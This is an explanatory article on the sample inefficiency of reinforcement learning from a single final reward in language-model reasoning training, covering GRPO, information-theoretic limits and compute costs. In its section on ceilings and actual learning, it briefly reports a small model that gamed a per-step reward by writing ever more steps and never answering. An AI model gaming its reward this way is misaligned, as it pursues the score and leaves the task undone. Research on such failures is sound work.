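# Why Reinforcement Learning from a Single Final Reward Is Sample-Inefficient on Long Reasoning Chains

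## How language models learn from tokens and from rewards

Reinforcement learning methods train a model by scoring what it does. A language model writes an answer, a checking program scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Since late 2024, AI companies have relied on reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The score usually comes once, after the last word, whereas supervised learning on existing text, the older way of training language models, corrects the model at every word. Several researchers have concluded from this contrast that the model learns very little from each long attempt in reinforcement learning.

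A maths problem from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, shows the difference. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The equation has only one real solution, so the sum is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2.

Suppose first that the training data contain a worked solution. Given the problem and the first few words of the solution, the model predicts the next word. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next word and corrects the model. It repeats this for each word, so a 300-word solution yields 300 corrections.

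Now suppose the model gets only the problem. It squares both sides, squares again, and correctly reaches x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. (An early version of DeepSeek's model got this far, then broke off to re-examine its steps.) The model in our example then tries some substitutions, drops them, checks a few cases, and after 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) answers 0. That is the sum of all four roots of this equation, but squaring introduced three of them, and those three do not solve the original problem. The model receives only the verdict "wrong", which does not indicate that most of the algebra was sound or that the mistake came near the end.

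The computer scientist Yann LeCun made an early version of this point in 2016. He compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry (recounted in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The argument became prominent in 2025, after reasoning models had made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training. The philosopher Toby Ord set it out in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the site of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab used it in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) to explain why reinforcement learning needs so few adjustable weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar case in a blog post and stressed that a model must already succeed fairly often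 before it can learn this way. A reply to Ord and Patel, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), accepts their basic arithmetic and examines why the method nevertheless works so well.

### Learning from tokens

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes: a common word, a piece of a rarer word, a digit, a symbol. Ord gives the vocabulary of GPT-3 as about 50,000 distinct tokens and that of GPT-4 as about 100,000. At each position in a text the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything that comes before. Next-token prediction means training the model to put a high probability on the token that in fact comes next. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly it fails:

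loss = −(1/N) × Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens, Σₜ sums over them, and log is the natural logarithm. A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. The algorithm then calculates how each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often many billions of them) affects the loss, and shifts them all slightly to lower it. At each position, this raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the score of every other token in the vocabulary in proportion to its probability.

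Pretraining applies this procedure to a very large body of text, tens of trillions of tokens for the leading models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then uses a much smaller set of prompts paired with example answers. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, another chapter of Lambert's book, explains that the loss function stays the same. The main change is that the algorithm leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers but not questions. Training on the worked solution to the square-root problem is SFT, but its targets are only one person's wording. If the solution opens with "Square both sides", the loss penalises "We square both sides", even though it is equally correct.

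### Learning from a final reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text it learns from. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer, is called an episode, rollout or trajectory. When the episode ends, a verifier scores it. In an example from Lambert, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and the model works through them and puts its result in a box. A short program then extracts the boxed number and compares it with 77. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0, regardless of the model's reasoning. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the model's code against a set of tests. A score given only at the end of an episode is called a final reward.

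DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of its model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, in nearly this way. It added a second reward, of equal weight, for keeping the reasoning between the right markers. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers of up to 32,768 tokens, a limit DeepSeek raised to 65,536 late in training. Lambert describes problems that take 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer.

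How does one number at the end change a model that made 10,000 choices? The aim is a higher average reward. Write p(answer) for the probability that the model writes a particular answer, and R for the reward of that answer. The average reward is then the sum of p(answer) × R over all possible answers. There are far too many answers to list, but a piece of calculus gets round this. The gradient of p, written ∇p, is the direction in which to move the parameters so that p rises fastest, and it equals p × ∇log p. The gradient of the average reward is therefore itself an average, that of R × ∇log p(answer), and the algorithm can estimate it from a handful of answers that the model has written. Since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. This gives the basic policy-gradient update:

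change in parameters ∝ A × Σₜ ∇log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and A is the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward. Subtracting the expected reward makes the update less noisy without changing its average. Every token in the answer becomes more likely at its position if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The update uses the reward only as a multiplier, so the verifier can be any program.

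*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that the policy-gradient update has the same form as the SFT update. Both sum ∇log p over the tokens of an answer, with a weight on each token. In SFT, the answer comes from outside the model and every weight is 1. In policy-gradient training, the model writes the answer and the weight is the advantage. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning falls between the two, since it uses the model's own answers but gives weight 1 to the correct ones and 0 to the rest.

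Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of all 10,000 tokens in the failed attempt, but it gives the step that reached the correct equation the same downward push as the step that spoilt the result.

### How GRPO compares answers within a group

To compute an advantage, the algorithm needs an estimate of the expected reward. PPO, an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, gets it from a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, which predicts the eventual reward at each token. Shao and colleagues objected to the memory and computation that this takes. They added that such a predictor may be hard to train when only the last token receives a score. Their alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average of the group as the expected reward:

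advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take four invented answers to the square-root problem:

| Answer | Length in tokens | Result | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | 14,000 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | 7,000 | (√(4a + 1) + 1)/2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

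The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. All 9,000 tokens of answer A get an advantage of +1.73, including any detours and mistakes that the model later corrected. All the tokens of the other three answers get −0.58. GRPO therefore penalizes answer C as much as answer B, although C contains the right quadratic equation, x² + x + 1 − a = 0, and its only mistake is to add both roots when x cannot be negative.

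The original formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so that long and short answers count equally. A token in D therefore gets twice the push of a token in C. The full method also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. Neither the limit nor the penalty depends on which steps of an answer were good.

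If two of the four answers had been right, the advantages would have been +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. With all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean, and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The division gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. For example, one success among 16 answers earns an advantage of 3.87, against 0.94 without the division. Lambert describes this as a bias, and a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for that reason. Lambert also notes that dropping it has a drawback, since a rare success on a hard question may be exactly what the model should learn from. Thinking Machines Lab subtracted only the mean in its experiments.

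### What "sparse" can mean

Papers in this field tend to call a final reward "sparse", a word that covers several problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses it both for groups in which every answer earns the same reward and for rewards from which a model cannot learn the individual steps of an argument. It helps to separate when the reward comes, how many rewards there are, and how fine-grained each one is.

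With a single final reward, the algorithm cannot learn from an attempt until the model has generated all 10,000 tokens. This takes time and computation, but the delay alone does not make the reward less informative. In other uses of reinforcement learning, a discount factor shrinks rewards that lie far in the future. For language models, Lambert notes, practitioners almost always set it to 1, so the final reward counts in full even for the first token. If every step were scored separately but all the scores arrived at the end, an algorithm that waits for the end of the episode anyway would compute the same update as if each score had arrived immediately.

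The whole answer also gets only one reward, which makes it hard to work out which of the many choices caused the result. This problem is called credit assignment. Shao and colleagues tried a version of GRPO with process rewards, in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards, so two tokens in the same answer can get different weights.

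Finally, the reward has low resolution. Answer C and a page of gibberish both earn 0. So does a correct solution without the required box around its result, a kind of failure that *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports as common. Partial credit would help. Some programming rewards, for instance, rise with the share of tests the code passes, though each is still a single number for the whole program, given at the end.

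Rare success is separate from all of these. It depends on the pass rate, which is the probability that one attempt by the current model succeeds at the task. The pass rate depends on the model as much as on the reward. For example, an easy problem can have a pass rate of one half even when its reward is late, single, and all-or-nothing.

### What "efficient" can mean

Sample efficiency is how much a model improves per episode or training example, and compute efficiency is how much it improves per unit of computation. A method can improve one without the other. For example, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Thinking Machines Lab found that in most fine-tuning, a model trained with LoRA learns as much from each example as one trained in full. LoRA is more compute-efficient, however, because it takes about 67% of the computation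 of full training, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing that work.

One method can also be more sample-efficient than another but less compute-efficient. Suppose one method needs 1,000 episodes of 10,000 tokens to reach a certain score, and another needs 5,000 examples of 500 tokens. The first is five times as sample-efficient, but it uses 10 million tokens while the second uses 2.5 million. If each token takes the same amount of compute in both, the second method is four times as compute-efficient.

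Ord's argument is about another quantity, information per token, which is the most a model could learn from each token it processes. This maximum does not determine either efficiency because, as Ord says, a model may learn less than the maximum, and some information is more useful than other information. For example, whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly ever does.

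*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* grants that reinforcement learning yields very little information per token, but still calls it "vastly more sample efficient than pretraining". Its evidence is general experience, mainly that strong gains often appear within ten training steps. However, each step is an update on a whole batch. With DeepSeek's settings of 32 questions and 16 answers each, ten steps take 5,120 episodes, or up to almost 168 million tokens at the limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. Gains that appear after few updates can therefore still require a lot of computation.

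## How many bits a final reward can carry

A final reward of "right" or "wrong" carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. It usually carries less, because the two outcomes are rarely equally likely. When a model nearly always fails at a problem, another failure provides almost no information.

Information theory puts a number on this. An event of probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. If a model has pass rate p, a success therefore carries −log₂ p bits and a failure −log₂(1 − p) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average, known as the entropy:

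h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits in a success | Bits in a failure | Average bits per attempt, h(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

At a pass rate of 0.001, a success carries about 10 bits, but it happens only once in 1,000 attempts, and the other 999 carry almost no information. The formula is symmetric, so a pass rate of 0.99 gives the same 0.08 bits as one of 0.01. Ord points out in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that this could make it harder for companies to get a competent model above 99% reliability, since they may have to train it on tasks it already does well.

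The formula does not include the length of the answer, so the limit on how many bits a final reward can carry is the same for a million tokens as for ten. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this kind of training to learning chess without a coach, where the player learns the result once per game, however many moves it took.

### Why the model's own tokens add nothing to the count

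The policy-gradient update for a 10,000-token answer is a sum of 10,000 gradients, each with as many entries as the model has parameters. Thinking Machines Lab gives a short proof that this update can still carry no more than one bit. The proof bounds how much an observer could learn from one update about the verifier's rule for assigning rewards, if the observer starts out knowing the model's parameters and training history but not the rule.

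The update is the product of S, the sum of ∇log p over the answer's tokens, and the advantage A. The model wrote the answer without access to the rule, so S alone reveals nothing about it. The proof then uses the data processing inequality, a theorem according to which no calculation on a set of data can add information about its source:

information in the update ≤ information in S and A together = information that A adds once S is known ≤ entropy of A

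If A can take only two values, its entropy is at most one bit. S determines which parameters move and in what proportion, while the reward determines only how far they move and whether they move in the direction of S or the opposite direction.

Unscored text also provides no training signal. If every answer got the same weight regardless of its reward, the average gradient at any position would be the sum of p × ∇log p over the vocabulary. That equals the sum of ∇p, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. A model that trains on its own unscored answers therefore drifts at random, with an average update of zero.

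*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) describes reinforcement learning as providing more data but less information than supervised fine-tuning. The model writes new answers on every pass through the problems, but nearly all of this text is noise. According to the paper, only the rewards carry information relevant to the task.

This helps explain a puzzle raised in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*. The essay argues that, on the bits-per-token view, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers should far outperform policy gradients, but reports that it does worse. A count of several bits per token applies to text the model didn't write. When the model wrote the answers itself, the only outside information is which of them passed the verifier, so supervised fine-tuning has no information advantage over policy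 gradients.

Even h(p) can overestimate the information a final reward adds. Suppose half of a model's attempts reach the length limit before producing an answer, and half of the rest succeed. The pass rate is 0.25, and h(0.25) is 0.81 bits. But an unfinished attempt always fails, so its reward adds no information for someone who has seen the attempt. The reward for a finished attempt adds one bit, so the average is 0.5 bits per attempt.

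Agents complicate the picture because they read text that they did not write. A coding agent runs its program and gets back an error message of, say, 200 tokens. At one bit per token the message holds 200 bits about how the program and the computer behave, against one bit at most in the final verdict. The standard update leaves nearly all of this unused. Its sum covers only the tokens that the model wrote, so the message can influence what the model writes next, but nothing in the update trains the model to expect such a message. (If the agent runs the verifier's own tests along the way, the proof above also needs amending, since S then depends on the rule.)

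Thinking Machines Lab presents the one-bit limit as a property of policy-gradient methods and says it may not hold for reinforcement learning in general. A model-based method, which trains the model to predict what it will observe, could learn far more from the same episode.

### Ord's estimate of bits per token

Comparing rewards with next-token prediction also requires an estimate of the information in a token of ordinary text. Ord starts with a model that knows nothing, for which identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Because some tokens are far more common than others, learning their frequencies reduces this to about 11 bits. Once the model can also use context, the next token becomes fairly predictable, and Ord puts the remainder at about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

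Ord checks this against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and about 10¹³ tokens of training text. That gives 3 bits of storage per token, and he is a little surprised at how well it fits. The fit is probably a coincidence, because he counts about 30 bits of storage per parameter, whereas Thinking Machines Lab cites research in which neural networks stored about 2. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored only 0.2 bits per training token. The lab also gives a lower figure for the text itself, a typical loss of around 1 bit per token.

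Ord had to guess the length of a reinforcement learning episode because the leading companies seldom publish it. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. He therefore assumed at least 10,000 tokens for early reasoning models. For longer tasks, he used figures from the evaluation organisation METR, which allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read. With that budget, o3 succeeded half the time at tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that the model wrote about 1 million of the 16 million tokens.

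The table shows how many times more information a token of pretraining text offers than a token of reinforcement learning, for each of the three figures above:

| Type of training | Bits per token, at most | Ratio at 3 bits per text token | Ratio at 1 bit | Ratio at 0.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reasoning models, 10,000 tokens per episode | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Long agent tasks, 1 million tokens per episode | 0.000001 | 3 million | 1 million | 200,000 |

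The doubts about the 3-bit figure could change the result by a factor of 15, which is far too little to close the gap. The table also assumes a pass rate of one half, the best case for reinforcement learning. At a pass rate of 0.1, every ratio roughly doubles. The table counts only tokens and does not account for the fact that generating a token takes more computing time than reading one.

Ord's caveats, that a model may learn less than the maximum and that information varies in usefulness, apply here too. He adds that partial credit might raise the maximum amount of information a reward can carry, and grants that there is room for his arguments "to carry a lot less weight than they initially suggest".

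He answers the caveat about learning less than the maximum. A final reward on a million-token task can teach at most one bit per million tokens. If pretraining taught less than that, GPT-4 would have learnt at most 10 million bits from its training text, or one for every 100,000 parameters. That is 1.25 megabytes, about the size of a long novel in plain text, and GPT-4 plainly knew much more. So, at least for very long episodes, pretraining teaches more per token in practice than a final reward could teach at best.

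### Patel's comparison, and what was wrong with it

Patel asked how the information in each sample changes as a model improves, using the simplest case, a one-token answer. For the prompt "The sky is", supervised training supplies the word "blue", which carries −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p. In reinforcement learning, the model samples a word and receives only a signal of whether it was right. That signal carries h(p) bits on average, where h is the binary entropy. An untrained model might start with a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, so it would take a very long time to sample the right word.

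Patel's curves for supervised and reinforcement learning cross at a pass rate of one half. Supervised learning yields more bits per sample below that rate, and reinforcement learning appears to yield more above it. He then redrew the chart with a logarithmic scale for the pass rate, assuming that each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computation. On that scale, reinforcement learning can compete only in a narrow range at the high end.

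Several readers objected that the comparison mixes two kinds of quantity. −log₂ p is the surprise of the one label that turned out to be correct, while h(p) is an average over both possible verdicts. A fair comparison would also average the label's surprise over all the answers that might turn out to be correct.

Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, that these are accurate, and that it guesses the first. The label then carries 1.16 bits on average, compared with 0.88 for the verdict on the guess. Patel's formulas also give 0.88 bits for the verdict but only 0.51 for the label, which makes reinforcement learning seem to be ahead. The 0.51 figure covers only the case where the first answer is correct. It leaves out the two less likely answers, which would be much more surprising and so carry more bits.

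| Possible answers | Label, Patel's formula | Label, averaged | Verdict on one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (0.7 and 0.3) | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Three (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) | 0.51 | 1.16 | 0.88 |
| 100,000, all equally likely | 16.6 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |

The objection is right. Anyone who has the label can work out the verdict on any guess, so a label always carries at least as much information as a verdict. Reinforcement learning therefore never provides more information than training on labels, whatever the pass rate. When there are only two possible answers, the two methods provide the same information, because a verdict of "wrong" reveals that the other answer is correct.

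Patel's main conclusion still holds, though, and his figures in the last row do not change. When every answer is equally likely, every label is equally surprising, so averaging makes no difference. In that row, the label carries about 92,000 times as much information as the verdict.

His logarithmic scale is more doubtful. Some readers pointed out that scaling laws describe a model's loss or error rate, not its pass rate. If going from 90% to 99% takes as much computation as getting to 90%, training spends much more of its time at high pass rates than his chart suggests. That extra time doesn't necessarily provide much information, because h(p) falls again as p approaches 100%.

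For longer answers, the gap between a demonstrated solution and a final reward depends on which information is counted. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a teacher shows it a correct solution. Under the simplest assumptions, the solution carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information on what makes an answer correct. This is almost 900 times as much as an attempt marked right or wrong, which carries 0.011 bits on average. Counting every token would make the gap far larger, since a 10,000-token solution at 3 bits per token holds 30,000 bits, but nearly all of those bits concern wording and the choice among equally good routes. If the engineers have no teacher and must find the solution by running the model 1,000 times, the gap closes, because 10 bits spread over 1,000 attempts is about 0.01 bits per attempt.

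### Partial credit and repeated attempts

A reward with B levels can carry at most log₂ B bits, so a reward with more than two levels can carry more than one bit. Ord mentions the extreme case of a score stored as a 32-bit number, which could in theory carry up to 32 bits. The arithmetic supports his doubt that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

If a programming task has ten tests and the reward is the share of tests passed, there are 11 possible scores. The reward can then carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, and it reaches that limit only if all 11 scores are equally likely. If 40% of programs pass no tests, 40% pass all ten, and the rest are spread evenly over the scores in between, the average is 2.2 bits. If nearly every program passes either all the tests or none, and the two outcomes are equally common, the average falls to about one bit, the same as for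 a pass/fail reward.

Different mistakes can also get the same score. A program that fails only the third test and one that fails only the ninth both get 0.9. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on giving models written feedback on each reasoning step, makes this point about scalar rewards in general.

GRPO collects rewards for several answers to each problem, and there are two ways to count the bits in such a group. Morris and colleagues multiply the number of answers by the entropy of one reward, so 16 answers carry up to 16 bits. Thinking Machines Lab counts the same way. Its experiment with 10,000 maths problems and 32 answers to each provides at most 320,000 bits, and the 5.3 million episodes that trained DeepSeek's R1-Zero provide 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. In the second method, the bits grow only with the logarithm of the group's size, so 16 answers carry at most log₂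 17, or 4.1 bits.

Both counts are correct limits, but for different kinds of task. The four answers to the square-root problem ended in four different results. Only one result can be correct, so either one of the four answers is right or none is. That makes five possibilities, so the four verdicts together carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If two of the answers had agreed, they would have received the same verdict, leaving four possibilities and at most 2 bits. In general, the verdicts on a group with M different results carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits.

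Suppose the four answers are programs and the verifier runs each one. Any combination of them may pass, which gives 16 possible patterns. If each program independently has an even chance of passing, the verdicts carry the full 4 bits. The count that grows in proportion to group size assumes this independence. The logarithmic count also uses the answers themselves and is usually tighter for problems with a single correct result. It would cut the 320,000 bits of the maths experiment to about 50,000 for one pass through the problems.

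Larger groups of attempts do not make up for a low pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.001, 16 verdicts together carry less than 0.2 bits. If a problem has a single short answer, that answer also limits the total information the verdicts can carry, however many attempts are made. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the correct answer holds just under 10 bits. Once the verdicts have revealed the answer, further verdicts on that problem carry no outside information.

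### A memorization experiment

A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tests the difference between labels and verdicts on a toy problem. A small neural network has to memorise one random number between 1 and N. In the supervised version it receives the number. In a second version it guesses, and receives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. In a third, the reward depends on how close the guess was. The author repeated each condition with ten random seeds and reports 60 runs in total, although three methods, three sizes and ten seeds would make 90. The table gives the number of episodes the network needed:

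| N | Supervised | Right-or-wrong reward | Distance-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 7,004 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | more than 10,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | more than 10,000 |

The supervised network needed two episodes at every size, while the number needed under the right-or-wrong reward grew almost in proportion to N. This is better evidence for the entropy formula than for the claim that a verdict carries one bit, which the author takes it to confirm. If each verdict carried a full bit, about seven would be enough for N = 100, since log₂ 100 is 6.6. Seven guesses are enough in the guessing game where the reply is "too high" or "too low", because each reply can halve the range. A right-or-wrong verdict on one guess among 100 carries only 0.08 bits, which accounts for most of the slowness.

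The network did not even use all of that information. When N is 100, blind guessing with no memory of earlier failures takes 100 attempts on average, and crossing off each failed guess takes about 50, but the network took 129. At every size, it needed more episodes than blind guessing would have, although the author fits a curve in which the number of episodes grows as N to the power 0.89 and reads this as slightly better than random search.

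The distance-based reward is very informative in principle, since one exact distance narrows the target down to at most two numbers, one on each side of the guess. Yet it produced by far the worst results. The author attributes this to the network earning partial credit and then no longer improving, but the post doesn't test that explanation. An attempt to repeat the experiment with language models failed, with only 3 of 120 runs reaching the target, which the author attributes to poor settings. The toy problem also involves no generalisation, so it is relevant to how many bits a reward can carry but hardly at all to reasoning.

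### Ceilings and actual learning

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density*, a Stanford course project by Gernitis, reports a similar result for a small language model trained on maths problems with three kinds of reward: one verdict per answer, one score per reasoning step, and one score per token from a stronger model. The untrained model solved 37.5% of the test problems. Training raised this to about 52% with a single verdict per answer, but only to 43% with a score for every token. With a score for each step, accuracy peaked at 48% and then fell to zero, as the model learned to write more and more steps without ever giving an answer.

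Each run lasted 100 updates of 16 answers, so the verdicts that produced the best result carried at most 1,600 bits. The two rewards that could carry more bits did worse, partly because they scored plausible steps or resemblance to the stronger model, while only the verdict depended on the correct answer. One small model and 100 test problems are too little evidence to show whether denser rewards help in general, and Thinking Machines Lab reports large savings from scoring every token.

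Shannon's measure of information also leaves out computation, counting everything that follows from known facts as already known. A 300-digit number determines its prime factors, so by this measure someone who has the number learns nothing from being given the factors, however long they would take to find. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes instead measuring the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and by that measure computation alone can create information.

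The answers to 10,000 AIME-style problems hold less than 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. If the verifier checks only the final number, these answers are the only outside information it supplies. Reinforcement learning can take billions of tokens to find which lines of reasoning lead to them. The entropy bound doesn't measure what the model discovers this way, because all of it follows from the problems and the answer key.

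## What a long episode costs in compute and time

The limit of one bit per pass-or-fail reward is only half of the comparison with pretraining. How much a model can learn per unit of computation is the product of two numbers:

bits per operation = episodes per operation × bits per episode

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. Longer episodes take more operations, which shrinks the first factor. They can also take hours to generate, which limits how often training can update the model, no matter how much computation a company can afford.

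### Counting operations

A language model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition to process a token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those. Learning from the token takes another 4N operations, because training also computes how each parameter affected the prediction. Pretraining therefore takes about 6N operations per token.

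In reinforcement learning, the model must generate each token, which takes 2N operations, before training on it, which takes another 6N, for a total of 8N. Many systems add further passes. *Taming the Long-Tail* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a GRPO step in which the model and a frozen reference copy each run a forward pass over every answer before the update, bringing the total to 12N. A token therefore takes between 1.3 and 2 times as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

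Episode length matters much more than that difference. An episode of 10,000 tokens takes at least 80,000N operations, as many as pretraining on about 13,000 tokens, and yields a single reward.

This count leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that uses information from earlier tokens. Attention takes more operations for later tokens, because there are more earlier tokens to process. In a typical model with 8 billion parameters (32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide), attention adds about a third to the operations for the 10,000th token. For the millionth token, it would take 33 times as many operations as everything else combined. A million-token episode would therefore take about 1,500 times as many operations as a 10,000-token one, although it is only 100 times as long. In practice, the software around long-running agents avoids much of this computation by replacing old parts of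 the history with summaries.

### Why writing is slower than reading

Operation counts understate the cost of generation, because the hardware performs those operations far less efficiently when a model writes than when it reads.

The parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a GPU (the type of processor that runs most AI training), can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory and perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second. To write one token, the GPU has to read all 16 gigabytes, which takes about 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units spend the rest of the time waiting for data. The GPU can't start on the next token early because that token depends on the current one.

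When the text already exists, the GPU can process all its tokens together and read the parameters only once. Ignoring attention, it takes about 0.16 seconds to process a finished answer of 10,000 tokens and about 48 seconds to generate it. Pretraining only processes existing text, and so does the training phase of reinforcement learning, since the answers are complete by then.

The usual remedy is to write many answers at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces one token for every answer. Memory limits the number of answers. For each one, the model keeps a cache of intermediate results for all the tokens so far, about 0.13 megabytes per token in the example model. A 10,000-token answer therefore needs 1.3 gigabytes, and an 80-gigabyte GPU has room for about 49 such answers beside the parameters. The GPU also has to reread all the caches each time it adds one token to every answer.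 With 49 full-length answers, it writes about 2,000 tokens per second in total, ten times as many as with one answer, but its arithmetic units are busy only about 4% of the time. *WAR* (2026), a paper on scheduling for agents, describes how growing caches force a system to shrink its batches, interrupt answers and later recompute what it discarded.

Larger batches also slow down each answer, in this example from about 210 tokens per second to 42. In mid-2025, DeepSeek served its models to customers at only about 20 tokens per second to batch as many answers as possible, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel and AJ, 2025).

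Speculative decoding reduces the delay from generating tokens one at a time. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first mismatch. This doesn't change the probabilities of the answers. Hu and colleagues, who keep retraining the small model on otherwise idle GPUs, report that the method makes reinforcement learning about 1.7 times as fast overall.

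### One training step in numbers

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Each update used 48 problems with 16 answers each, or 768 answers of up to about 14,000 tokens. If the answers average 10,000 tokens, one update covers 7.7 million tokens:

| | Writing the answers | Training on them |
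|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 2N | 6N |
| Operations per update | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPUs | 64 | 16 |
| Operations per GPU | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ |

Writing accounts for a quarter of the operations but uses four fifths of the GPUs. If both groups of GPUs are equally busy, a writing operation takes 12 times as much GPU time as a training operation. This ratio does not depend on the assumed length.

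About 1,000 updates took 1,500 GPU-hours, so one update took around 68 seconds on the 80 GPUs, or 7 GPU-seconds per answer. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a much larger model, at 100,000 GPU-hours, which comes to 68 GPU-seconds for each of its 5.3 million episodes. They also put it at 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so one episode used about as much compute as pretraining on 100,000 tokens. The whole run still used much less compute than pretraining because DeepSeek ran comparatively few episodes.

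Other measurements also show generation taking most of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 80 methods, cites earlier figures of about 70%, 85% and, for very long answers, over 90% of each training step. Its own measurements, on shorter answers, gave 49% and 58%. In a coding experiment in *PEARL* (2026), generation took 81.8% of the time even though it had four times as many GPUs as training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, estimates that its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 14 times as much compute for generation as for training.

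Training on an episode can also take a lot of compute when the model works as an agent. An agent may hand parts of a task to helper agents, or summarise its history and continue from the summary, so one episode branches into many texts to train on. In *QwenGyre*, a paper from Alibaba, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that training on at most five branches per episode took a quarter less time than training on all of them, with similar scores.

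### How many updates fit into a month

The tokens of one answer have to be generated one after another, even with more GPUs. At 50 tokens per second, a million-token episode takes 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. If every update has to wait for episodes written by the latest version of the model, a 30-day month allows about 130 updates, even if the training itself takes no time. Doubling the number of GPUs can double the number of episodes per update, which makes the direction of each update less noisy but doesn't allow more updates.

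| Training run | Time per update | Updates in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters, maths | 68 seconds | 38,000 |
| ByteDance, 32 billion parameters, reasoning | 41 minutes | 1,050 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2.4 trillion parameters, software agents | 1.6 hours | 460 |
| Invented case, a million tokens at 50 per second | 5.6 hours | 130 |

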